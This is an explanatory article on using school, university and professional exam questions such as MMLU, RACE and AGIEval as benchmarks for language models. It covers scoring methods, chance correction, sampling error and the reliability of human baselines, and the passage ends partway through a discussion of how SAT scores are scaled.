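# Human examination questions as benchmarks for language models

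## How language models are tested and what an exam question bank is

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT produce their replies this way, one piece at a time. To compare models, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a scoring rule. Until about 2020, the best-known benchmarks consisted of language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Since then, developers have often reported scores on thousands of questions from school, university and professional examinations.

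Researchers disagree about what those scores measure. Some see exam questions as the natural test for a program that has processed a large part of the written internet, and some value official examinations because people take them too. Others prefer a wider range of tasks, or doubt that an examination written for people measures anything definite in a machine. Understanding this disagreement requires knowing how a model's score is calculated.

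### Training a model and putting a question to it

Models work with tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of documents. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Filtered web pages made up 60% of the training mix. The rest came from a second web collection, two collections of books and English-language Wikipedia.

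Developers can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of one particular task. Fine-tuning typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples and produces strong scores. But a fine-tuned model can pick up accidental features of the examples, such as a word that appears mostly in wrong answers, and Brown and colleagues warned that this can make comparisons with people unfair.

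*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning, so the model's parameters did not change. The task was put into the prompt, the text that the model receives and continues. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, reproduces the paper's illustration. A zero-shot prompt has the instruction "Translate English to French:" and then "cheese =>", and the model supplies the translation. A one-shot prompt adds a solved example between them, "sea otter => loutre de mer". A few-shot prompt has several examples, usually 10 to 100 for GPT-3, as many as would fit.

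Examples in the prompt still make a difference. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples (zero-shot), 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Some of that gain may come from the examples showing what sort of answer is accepted. Brown and colleagues pointed out that even a person asked to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash might not know what to put in it without an example.

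### Task suites

A task suite is a benchmark that combines several language tasks. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) has nine, all on English sentences or pairs of sentences, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, or whether two questions mean the same thing. Most tasks came with training examples for fine-tuning, from 634 for the smallest task to 393,000 for one of the largest. Developers uploaded their model's answers to a website, which returned a score for each task and an average.

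Models passed the human baseline on GLUE (the score of a group of people on the same items) within little more than a year. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) replaced GLUE with eight harder tasks, two of them carried over. One of those two is Recognizing Textual Entailment. In a sample item, the model reads that Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer at 44, and must decide whether it follows that "Christopher Reeve had an accident." Reeve did have a riding accident, but the right answer is no because nothing in the text implies it.

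Another SuperGLUE task, Choice of Plausible Alternatives, is about causes and effects. Given the sentence "My body cast a shadow over the grass", the model has to pick the more likely cause, either that the sun was rising or that someone had cut the grass.

Neither item requires any study. SuperGLUE's designers wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do, and they excluded anything that needed specialist knowledge, such as medical notes. They also left out some tasks in which the model writes freely, because automatic scores for such tasks match human judgments poorly. Translation has this problem. Researchers commonly score it with BLEU, which measures how much the model's output overlaps with reference translations.

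### An exam question and two ways to score it

An exam question bank is a benchmark made of questions written for, or modelled on, exams that people sit. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known one, MMLU, which has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects.

One of its questions, which appears in Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, concerns how glucose gets into a muscle cell. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts openly available models and has run a public ranking of them.) The prompt contains the question and four lettered options and ends with "Answer:". Suppose a model then gives these probabilities for the next token, invented here for the illustration:

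| Next token | What it stands for | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | through transporter proteins called GLUT4 (correct) | 0.21 |
| B | only when insulin is present | 0.12 |
| C | by way of hexokinase, an enzyme | 0.05 |
| D | through transporters for certain acids | 0.02 |
| The | the start of a full sentence | 0.35 |
| Anything else | | 0.25 |

Hendrycks and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the four answer letters. A model earned the point if the correct letter had the highest probability of the four, even if the model was more likely to begin its response with "The" than with any of the letters.

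The alternative is to let the model write a reply and then look for the letter in it. Here the most likely reply begins with "The". It may go on to name option A, or discuss muscle cells and never name a letter. Whether the reply is marked correct depends on the rule for finding the answer in it. For example, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) counts a reply as correct if the text, or its last non-empty line, begins with the right letter.

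For many models, it hardly matters whether the answer is taken from letter probabilities or from the letter the model writes. Hugging Face tested LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta, on MMLU and got 63.6% with the first method and 63.7% with the second. When Hugging Face instead compared the probabilities of complete answers, letter and wording together, the model scored 48.8% and fell behind Falcon-40B, which it had beaten under both other methods. A long answer is less probable than a short one simply because it has more tokens, so Brown and colleagues, who scored GPT-3 by the wording of the options, usually divided by length. On a few benchmarks they instead divided by the probability of the same words after a bare "Answer:", so that stock phrases did not score higher just for being common.

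Reading the written answer has since become the usual method for commercial models, partly because token probabilities are not always available. Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, adopted it for Stanford's public comparison of models because many companies' interfaces no longer supplied them. Claude 3 tended to reply in full sentences, so they added the instruction "Answer with only a single letter." *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark built on fables, also lacked probabilities for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning models it tested.

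Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so the first token they produce may be of little use for scoring. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) instead lets the model write freely, then passes the text to a second model with instructions to find the final choice without solving the question. The second model can also report that the text contains no clear answer or several conflicting ones.

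First-token probabilities can also go wrong in other ways. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) describes a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked for a forecast of how many readers in 100 would give a certain answer. The most probable first token was "A", although the reply should have been a number.

### Chance, error and averages

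With four options, random guessing earns 25%, the chance level. To correct for it, suppose a test-taker knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. Accuracy is then k + (1 − k) × chance. Solving for k gives the chance-corrected score:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% on MMLU with a few examples in the prompt. Correcting for blind guessing among four options gives 0.189 / 0.75, or about 25%. With ten options, the same 43.9% would correct to about 38%, so the correction matters when comparing benchmarks with different numbers of options. The assumption of blind guessing is crude, though. Someone who can rule out exactly two of the four options on every question, and guesses between the other two, will average 50% and get a corrected score of 33% without being sure of any answer.

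The correction can change how models rank. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives a hypothetical example. Model A scores 0% on a benchmark with free-form answers and 52% on one with two options, while model B scores 10% and 40%. A has the higher raw average, 26% to 25%. After correction, A's 52% becomes 4% and B's 40%, which is below chance, becomes zero, so B leads 5% to 2%. But this reversal depends on rounding B's negative score up to zero. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, allows negative scores. Under that rule, B's 40% would become −20% and A would stay ahead.

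A score also has sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a model gets a proportion p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 3 percentage points on 100 questions and about 0.25 points on 14,000, roughly the size of MMLU's test set. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the score on 100 questions could be off by almost 6 points and the score on 14,000 by about half a point.

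The difference between two models' scores also has a standard error. If each score has a standard error of 3 points and the models' results are uncorrelated, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 3² + 3², or about 4.2 points. The same questions are usually hard for different models, so Miller recommends comparing models question by question, which reduces this error. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, it falls to 3 points.

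*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A model's overall score depends on whether it is averaged over questions or over subjects. If a model gets 40% of a bank's 1,500 law questions right and 90% of its 100 marketing questions, its score is 43% averaged over questions but 65% averaged over subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues computed MMLU accuracy over all the questions, whereas the Hugging Face ranking took the plain average of the subject scores, as its staff explained in *MMLU reproducibility issue* (2023). GLUE averages over tasks. Its smallest test set has 146 items and its largest has 391,000, so one item in the smallest set carries as much weight as about 2,700 in the largest.

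### School examinations before 2020

*RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017), a forerunner of MMLU, collected 97,687 questions on 27,933 short passages from English examinations for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. The researchers wanted questions written by teachers because other reading tests of the time relied on crowd workers or automatic generation, and a program could answer many of those questions by matching words.

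One passage in RACE is set in the days when the receiver of a letter paid the postage. A girl hands a letter back to the mailman, saying she cannot afford it, but she already knows her fiancé's news from signs he put on the envelope. The question is why she returned the letter, and the option that she had no money is wrong. The best models in 2017 scored 43% on RACE, against an estimated human ceiling of 95%.

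Each passage in RACE has several questions, which violates the usual standard error formula's assumption that questions are independent. Miller found that accounting for this raised the standard error by only 10% on the high-school part of RACE, but tripled it on DROP, another reading test, which has many more questions per passage.

The AI2 Reasoning Challenge tests science rather than reading. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues gathered 7,787 multiple-choice questions written for American pupils in grades 3 to 9 for *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018). They then ran two simple programs on the questions. One searched a large collection of web text for a sentence resembling the question plus an answer option, and the other picked the option whose words most often occur near the words of the question. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge Set.

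A question about what a barometer measures was too easy for the Challenge Set, because many web pages mention barometers and pressure together. The set does include a question about which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but "mineral" occurs far more often near "hardness", another of the options. No system that Clark and colleagues tried did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge Set. Their best scored 27.1% on 1,172 test questions, and the margin of error at chance level was 2.5 points, which matches the formula above. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) still uses the set, with and without written reasoning.

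The same institute, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had been working since 2014 on Aristo, a system for answering school science questions. In 2016 the best system anywhere scored 59.3% on an eighth-grade science exam. In *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) reported that Aristo scored 91.6% on New York's Grade 8 questions and over 83% on its Grade 12 questions. Most of the improvement came from pretrained language models, which the team fine-tuned first on RACE and then on science questions.

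Aristo's 91.6% covers only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, about a quarter of the Grade 8 examination. The test set had 119 of these questions, so the standard error is about 2.5 points and the 95% interval runs from roughly 87% to 97%. Aristo averaged a similar 93.3% on newer examinations, from 2017 to 2019. The team also retrained one of Aristo's language models on the answer options alone, and it got 38% right across all their science questions. The options therefore contained some clues to the answers, but far too few to explain the full score. Adding four more wrong options, chosen to fool the system, lowered Aristo's score by about 10%.

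Clark and colleagues, who did not claim that Aristo answered questions the way a pupil would, asked how far a machine that works differently has the skills an examination is meant to test. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. Bean and colleagues write that if a test of "intelligence" has high construct validity, a model that does well on it is in some sense intelligent, but if validity is low, the same score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

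## The case for exam questions as a test of what models learn from reading

When Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU in September 2020, language models scored close to people on the main task suites but were still far worse than people at understanding language in general. The researchers concluded from this gap that the suites were missing something. Models had processed all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites in pretraining, but hardly any benchmark had questions about the specialised subjects in those texts. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed testing models on the subjects people study, with questions like those in human examinations.

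### How models caught up with GLUE and SuperGLUE

The GLUE benchmark appeared in 2018. OpenAI's first GPT model scored 72.8 on it, and BERT, a Google model that developers fine-tune for each task, scored 80.2. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) measured human performance at 87.1. The best model scored 83.9 as of 24 May 2019, and by early July another had reached 88.4, according to the paper by Wang and colleagues that introduced SuperGLUE.

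Progress on SuperGLUE was just as fast at first:

| Date | Model | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BERT | 69.0 |
| Summer 2019 | RoBERTa, Facebook's retrained BERT | 84.6 |
| October 2019 | T5, from Google | 88.9 |
| 29 December 2020 | DeBERTa, from Microsoft | 89.9 |
| | Human baseline | 89.8 |

The BERT and RoBERTa scores come from *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond* (2021), a review of language models for information-systems researchers. The T5 and DeBERTa scores come from the papers that introduced those models, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) and *DeBERTa* (2020). DeBERTa passed the human baseline three months after MMLU came out, so Hendrycks and colleagues were referring to T5 when they called performance on SuperGLUE "essentially human-level".

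### From task suites to examinations

Hendrycks and colleagues asserted, without measuring it, that models remained far below people in overall language understanding. Some evidence supported this. GLUE included a diagnostic set of sentence pairs that experts had written to test particular features of language, such as double negation. Wang and colleagues reported that models scored 0.42 on this set and people scored 0.80, on a correlation scale where 1 is perfect. On some features the models did no better than chance.

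Hendrycks and colleagues thought harder language tasks would not stay useful for long, because models were already approaching human scores on several new tests of common sense. Those tests cover abilities that "almost every child has", whereas pretraining exposes a model to a great deal of medicine, law and economics. Earlier work had shown that models retain some facts from pretraining, but nobody had measured their knowledge across many fields.

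Hendrycks and colleagues also objected to large training sets. GLUE and SuperGLUE supply examples for fine-tuning, and a model can learn cues that work only in those examples. People don't learn a subject from a large stock of questions. American law, for instance, fills a 164-volume encyclopedia, the *Corpus Juris Secundum*, but fewer than 5,000 questions from the multistate bar examination were available. They thought it implausible that anyone could learn all of law from practice tests, so they gave MMLU no large training set and tested GPT-3 with at most five solved examples in the prompt.

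The worry about cues was well founded. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) describes several cases. BERT seemed nearly as good as people at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but much of its success came from word patterns that accompanied the right answers. On sentence pairs that broke those patterns, its accuracy fell to chance or below. Other models could do better than always guessing the most common answer without seeing the first sentence of the pair, partly because crowd workers asked to write a contradiction had often used a negation.

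Fine-tuning also gave models far more practice than people had. The workers who set GLUE's human baseline saw 20 practice examples per task, while BERT had up to 393,000. When Nangia and Bowman limited BERT to 500 examples per task, its GLUE average fell from 80.5 to 68.5.

Dropping the training set doesn't remove every shortcut. Answer options can contain clues, as they did in Aristo's science questions. Practice questions are also on the web, so they may end up in pretraining data. Hendrycks and colleagues looked for signs of memorised questions and found none, but that check needs re-examining alongside later evidence on contamination.

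Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice for MMLU because it is easy to mark. Some researchers wanted to judge models by the text they write, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test machines through conversation, but Hendrycks and colleagues objected that such text is notoriously hard to evaluate and has no standard measure. Multiple choice leaves out part of what they wanted to test, however. They wrote that legal understanding includes giving answers with conditions and explanations, while a model taking MMLU only has to choose an answer that somebody else has written.

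### What went into MMLU

Graduate and undergraduate students collected the 15,908 questions by hand from free sources online. These included practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination, which many American universities use for graduate admissions, and for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Others came from material for undergraduate courses and for readers of Oxford University Press books.

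The 57 subjects fall into four groups: humanities, social sciences, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and a mixed group that includes medicine and business. Some subjects appear at more than one level. High School Psychology has questions like those in Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for college credit, while Professional Psychology uses practice questions for a licensing exam.

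Each subject has five questions that serve as worked examples in the prompt. Across all subjects, another 1,540 questions are for adjusting a model's settings, and 14,079 form the test. Every subject has at least 100 test questions, which is more than most exams for people have.

Careful reading is enough to answer the SuperGLUE item about Christopher Reeve, but the following law question also requires some knowledge of law. An encyclopedia salesman ignores a sign telling trespassers to proceed at their own risk. As he drives towards the house, a powerful explosive charge buried in the driveway goes off and injures him. The test-taker must decide whether he can recover damages from the owner. One option is that he cannot, because he ignored the warning. That is wrong, since a sign does not entitle an owner to set a deadly trap.

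### The first scores

| Test-taker | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
| GPT-3, 2.7 billion parameters | 25.9% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 24.9% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion | 26.0% |
| Crowd workers | 34.5% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 43.9% |
| UnifiedQA, 11 billion | 48.9% |
| Experts (estimate) | 89.8% |

The GPT-3 scores are few-shot. With no examples in the prompt, the largest version got about 37.7%.

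These results support the claim that the older suites had left something untested. T5 had come within a point of the human baseline on SuperGLUE, but UnifiedQA, a version of T5, scored about 41 points below the expert estimate on MMLU. The largest GPT-3 had scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE with 32 examples in the prompt, so it too had much more room to improve on MMLU than on SuperGLUE.

UnifiedQA's score complicates another part of the argument, because its developers had fine-tuned it on earlier question sets, including RACE. It beat a GPT-3 model about 16 times its size that had no such fine-tuning. Even the smallest UnifiedQA, with 60 million parameters, scored 29.3%, higher than the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that size matters a great deal and that fine-tuning also helps.

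An MMLU score depends both on what a model has learned from reading and on whether it can handle a question with four options. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 may have learned some answers but failed to match them to the right letters. UnifiedQA didn't face quite the same difficulty, because Hendrycks and colleagues counted the option that overlapped most with its output text as its answer.

### Two very different human scores

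Hendrycks and colleagues recruited the crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers had no special training in the subjects, and their score of 34.5% falls to about 13% after correction for blind guessing.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at 89.8% without having anyone take the test. For examinations with published results, they used the accuracy of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, which was around 87% for the medical licensing examination. For the others, they made what they called "an educated guess". The combined figure coincidentally equals the human baseline on SuperGLUE.

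The 89.8% estimate is roughly the score of a panel of specialists, each answering questions in their own field. No single person is likely to be near the top in law, medicine, physics and accounting at once. The estimate is a reasonable target for a model meant to cover all these fields, but a model that scores below it may still answer more questions correctly across the 57 subjects than any living person could.

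GLUE's human baseline came from crowd workers, while MMLU's standard was expert performance. If Hendrycks and colleagues had used crowd workers as the standard for MMLU, GPT-3 would have been superhuman in the paper that introduced the test. Using experts left models much more room to improve, partly because the standard for "human-level" was stricter and not only because the questions were harder.

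### Knowledge without the usual order

GPT-3's scores ranged from 69% in US Foreign Policy to 26% in College Chemistry. It got 47.4% in College Medicine and 35.0% in College Mathematics, but only 29.9% in Elementary Mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues remarked that it had learned subjects in an unusual order compared with how they are taught.

With 100 questions, the minimum for a subject, the scores of 35.0% in College Mathematics and 29.9% in Elementary Mathematics would each have a standard error of almost 5 points, so the 5-point gap between them could easily be chance. The 17-point gap between College Medicine and Elementary Mathematics is too large to be easily explained by chance, even with only 100 questions in each subject.

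Nine of GPT-3's ten lowest-scoring subjects were in STEM and relied on mathematics or calculation. In one example from Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-3 correctly continued a text explaining the order of operations in arithmetic, with parentheses first, but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. They suggested that it picked up facts more readily than procedures. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 also did badly in Professional Law and in Moral Scenarios, where models judge whether actions are wrong.

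The model's confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy. In some subjects, the average probability it gave to its answers differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. When asked how many chromosomes human somatic cells contain, it chose 23 with 97.5% confidence, but the correct answer is 46 (23 pairs).

Models have since overcome their weakness in calculation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But in 2020 the breakdown by subject was useful because it showed researchers where a model was failing, which a single average could not do.

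Hendrycks and colleagues also tried to train a model to specialize in law. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on about 2,000 extra law questions, and it scored 32.8% on Professional Law. They then continued its pretraining on about 1.6 million summaries of legal cases before fine-tuning it again, which raised the score to 36.1%. They concluded that more pretraining on good legal text helps but may not be enough.

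This result seems to count against the idea that models can learn law by reading it, but a larger model might have learned more from the same case summaries. RoBERTa-base has only 125 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the largest GPT-3. Hendrycks and colleagues were unsure that larger models would solve the problem, because such models would need much more text and little exists on obscure subjects.

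### Had models really matched people on the older suites?

The case for MMLU began with models' near-human scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE. If the human baselines were too low, the simpler explanation for those scores is that models had not yet caught up with people even on the tasks in those two benchmarks.

Nangia and Bowman acknowledged this possibility and called their GLUE figure "conservative". For most tasks they took 500 test examples, collected answers from five crowd workers on each, and used the majority answer. When judging whether sentences were grammatical, their workers scored 66.4, while doctoral students in linguistics had scored 71.3 in an earlier study. On examples where all five workers agreed, people's overall score rose from 87.1 to 93.7, while BERT's rose only from 80.5 to 83.5. Selecting examples on which people agree favours people, but the comparison still suggests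 that unclear instructions and ambiguous items had lowered the workers' scores.

Declerck and colleagues found similar problems in SuperGLUE. On six of its tasks, the human scores came from samples of 100 test items, while models answered the full test sets. On one of these tasks, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages, people scored 89.0 and DeBERTa scored 90.4. With 100 questions, the standard error of the human score is about 3 points, so the gap is no real evidence that DeBERTa was better. Pay for the human test-takers also varied, from $3.60 an hour on one reading task to $23.75 on others, and low pay may have led to careless answers.

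Some of the answer keys were wrong too. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key gives "true" as the answer to whether washing your hair with shower gel is bad. A person who reads the passage correctly is therefore marked wrong, while a fine-tuned model may be marked right because it has picked up some regularity in the data.

This effect is easiest to see in MultiRC, a SuperGLUE reading task where a question can have several correct answers. In one item about what changes an object's motion, the answer key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. DeBERTa scored 88.2 and 63.7 on the task's two measures, well above the human scores of 81.8 and 51.9. T5's developers had seen a similar gap in 2019 and suspected that the scoring favoured machines.

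DeBERTa's entire lead over people, a tenth of a point overall, came from that task. On the other seven tasks, people averaged 93.1 and DeBERTa averaged 91.9. DeBERTa beat the human score on only three of the eight tasks. The AI Index (2021), Stanford's yearly survey of the field, also cautioned that a higher average did not mean models had passed people on every task.

*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) put people ahead of a stronger version of DeBERTa, by 88.7 to 87.6, using a geometric mean, which gives more weight to low scores. But that calculation included two diagnostic sets that the official average leaves out. On the eight official tasks alone, DeBERTa leads with either an arithmetic or a geometric mean.

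Declerck and colleagues concluded that claims of superhuman performance had no sound basis at the time. They conceded that nobody had shown these claims to be false either, since people and models had not been compared under fair conditions. They recommended better-paid and better-trained human test-takers, new test items, and explanations alongside answers. These changes would improve language tasks without turning them into examinations.

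Weak human baselines would count against the opening of the argument for MMLU more than the rest of it. They would explain why models seemed to equal people on tasks they had not mastered. But benchmarks would still have had too few questions about law or medicine, and it would still not have been sensible to test a model's knowledge by giving it thousands of practice examples. A suite on which the best score had risen by 20 points in five months was also going to need replacing, whatever the right human figure was.

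### From broad to general

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that MMLU measures "arbitrary real-world *text* understanding". They reasoned that its many subjects and several levels of difficulty take it beyond common sense and narrow linguistic skill. It covers more knowledge than SuperGLUE does, but success on it may not show a general ability to understand text.

GLUE was also meant to measure a kind of generality. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), which criticizes benchmarks that researchers treat as measures of general ability, describes the reasoning. People who know a language can use it for any task involving that language, so a benchmark could test whether what a model learns about language on one task carries over to others. This kind of generality is specific, and researchers can possibly define it well, but the field came to treat GLUE as a marker of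 general progress.

MMLU's generality comes instead from its number of subjects, but the 57 subjects are not a random sample of what people know. The students needed free questions with definite answers, and examinations provide many more of these for some fields than for others. MMLU has separate subjects for US history and US foreign policy, for example, but nothing on how to repair a boiler or calm a frightened child, and no question requires a model to write an essay or hold a conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged part of this limitation when they noted that people also learn through images, sound and physical interaction, which MMLU leaves out.

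A high score on MMLU is good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions across many academic and professional subjects. It would be evidence of general understanding only if models that do better on MMLU also do better on tasks unlike it. The 2020 results could not establish this, and there was reason to check, because GPT-3 did better on college medicine than on arithmetic.

### How MMLU became a standard

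*Successful language model evals*, by Jason Wei, who helped create two benchmarks, gives a practical account of why some benchmarks catch on. Wei notes that influential papers on Gopher, Chinchilla and Flan-PaLM, three models from Google and DeepMind, promoted MMLU. MMLU also meets his criteria for success: a single overall score, well over 1,000 questions and a subject that researchers consider important. GLUE and SuperGLUE fell out of use because models reached top scores so soon that developers could no longer show large gains. BIG-Bench, a much larger collection of tasks that Wei admired, was too much trouble to run.

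Most of these reasons concern convenience and publicity. They explain why developers adopted MMLU, but would apply just as well to a benchmark that measured something less interesting.

In May 2024, Mai and Liang wrote that developers reported MMLU prominently for virtually all language models. The scores were not always comparable. Google had compared Gemini Ultra's score of 90.04% with a GPT-4 score obtained by ordinary few-shot prompting, although Gemini Ultra had worked through each question several times and given the majority answer if enough of the attempts agreed. Its score was above the 89.8% expert estimate, but with ordinary prompting it fell to 83.7%.

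Mai and Liang reran the test on 25 models with prompts as uniform as the companies' systems allowed. Most results were close to the published ones, and thirteen models did slightly better than their developers had reported. But GPT-4 dropped from 86.4% to 82.4%, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 from 78.5% to 73.5%. These drops are many times larger than the sampling error on 14,000 questions, so when companies report their own scores, a lead of two or three points could come entirely from the prompts.

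Even the lower GPT-4 score was nearly double GPT-3's score in 2020. Stanford HAI now lists SuperGLUE and MMLU among the benchmarks where leading models meet or exceed the human baseline, and describes MMLU as still widely cited. The British government's public library of tests includes MMLU, and UK Government BEIS's *MMLU* page also refers to OpenAI's translation of it into other languages.

However, MMLU is now of little use for telling the leading models apart. In early 2026, the top 15 models all scored above 87% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options per question. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares commercial models, lists MMLU-Pro among its "legacy" tests.

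## The case for official examinations as a standard shared with people

MMLU drew on free practice questions, and its expert score was partly a guess. In *AGIEval*, Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2023) proposed using official examinations instead. Societies already use these to decide who may enter a university or practise law, and millions of people sit them every year. A model that answers the same questions can therefore be compared with a standard that people already accept.

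Zhong and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, objected that suites such as GLUE consisted of artificial tasks built to test particular machine skills, and that most of these tasks required simple understanding of a text and little complex reasoning. They considered MMLU an improvement but objected that its questions were all in English and its sources were unclear. The complaint about sources is only partly fair, because Hendrycks and colleagues did name several, though these included practice questions, which are not official papers. OpenAI had also reported GPT-4's results on human examinations, including a bar exam, but had not released the questions or the model's answers, whereas Zhong and colleagues published both for their own benchmark.

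### What AGIEval contains

AGIEval has 8,062 questions in 20 tasks:

| Examination | Candidates a year | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gaokao, the Chinese college entrance exam | 12 million | 2,080 |
| Chinese civil service exam | 2 million | 1,302 |
| SAT, for American college admission | 1.7 million | 426 |
| Chinese lawyer qualification test | 820,000 | 2,000 |
| GRE and GMAT, for graduate and business schools | 340,000 and 150,000 | 254 |
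| AMC and AIME, American school mathematics competitions | 300,000 and 3,000 | 1,000 |
| LSAT, for American law schools | 170,000 | 1,000 |

Zhong and colleagues left out of AGIEval every question that needs a human marker, so that anyone could reproduce the scores automatically. They kept multiple-choice questions and some short-answer mathematics questions. This changes some examinations a great deal. The GMAT, for example, tests writing, verbal reasoning and data analysis, but AGIEval represents both it and the GRE with the same 254 algebra word problems.

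Only the Gaokao and SAT questions, about 31% of the total, were newly collected. The rest came from earlier research datasets, some of which were less closely tied to official papers than the table suggests. For the lawyer qualification test, AGIEval draws on *JEC-QA* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2019), which combined 2,700 questions from the national examinations of 2009 to 2017 with 30,371 practice exercises from websites. Removing duplicates left 26,365 questions, so at most about a tenth can have come from official papers. On this examination, AGIEval is open to much the same complaint that its creators made about MMLU.

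The civil service questions are better sourced. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020) took them from the examination's official website for *LogiQA* and hired professionals to translate them into English. In one question, Hank tells Jimmy that he will go climbing tomorrow if it doesn't rain. It drizzles, Hank goes climbing anyway, and Jimmy accuses him of breaking his word. The right answer is that Jimmy's reasoning is illogical, since Hank never said what he would do in the rain. AGIEval has 651 of these questions in both Chinese and English.

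### GPT-4's results

With no worked examples but with a chain of thought, GPT-4 averaged 58.4%, against 67% for average candidates and 91% for top ones. ChatGPT averaged 43.2%. GPT-4's figure includes an extra run of the SAT reading test without its passages, and the 20 tasks alone average 60.0%. The range across tasks was very wide:

| Task | GPT-4 | Average candidates | Top candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
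| SAT mathematics | 95.0% | 66% | 94% |
| Gaokao English | 92.5% | 69% | 91% |
| LSAT reading comprehension | 85.1% | 56% | 91% |
| LSAT logical reasoning | 80.6% | 56% | 91% |
| Gaokao mathematics, multiple choice | 50.7% | 73% | 96% |
| Mathematics competitions | 47.7% | 40% | 90% |
| Gaokao physics | 45.5% | 71% | 94% |
| LSAT analytical reasoning | 34.4% | 56% | 91% |
| Lawyer qualification, case analysis | 29.8% | 58% | 85% |

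GPT-4 scored almost 50 points higher on SAT mathematics than on Gaokao physics, while the figure for average candidates is 5 points lower on SAT mathematics. If those figures are roughly right, the physics paper was not simply harder for everyone. A shared standard is supposed to provide this kind of information, which a model's score alone can't.

Part of the contrast came from written reasoning, which raised GPT-4's score on SAT mathematics from 64.6% to 95.0% but its score on Gaokao physics only from 39.0% to 45.5%. Zhong and colleagues had experts read 100 of ChatGPT's wrong answers on each task. The experts found that ChatGPT had usually understood the question and was weakest at reasoning. In physics, for instance, it confused the vertical and horizontal speed of a moving object.

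### Where the human figures came from

Zhong and colleagues describe their average and top figures as the scores of the median candidate and the top 1%, or the top 10% for the lawyer qualification test. This description doesn't fit every task, and even where it does fit, the figures are not percentages of questions answered correctly.

For the SAT, LSAT, GRE, GMAT and Gaokao, they rescaled scores so that full marks became 100. But examination scores often don't start at zero. Each section of the SAT runs from 200 to 800, according to College Board's *SAT Practice Test Worksheet* (2024). College Board's *SAT Raw Score to Scaled Score Ranges* (2012) shows that a candidate in 2011 who earned 30 of the 54 marks in mathematics received 530 to 540. Dividing 530 by 800 gives 66%, but 30 out of 54 is 56%. A candidate with zero marks received 210 to 260, which the same division would turn into 26%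 to 33%. The marks weren't a simple count of right answers either, since totals could fall below zero.

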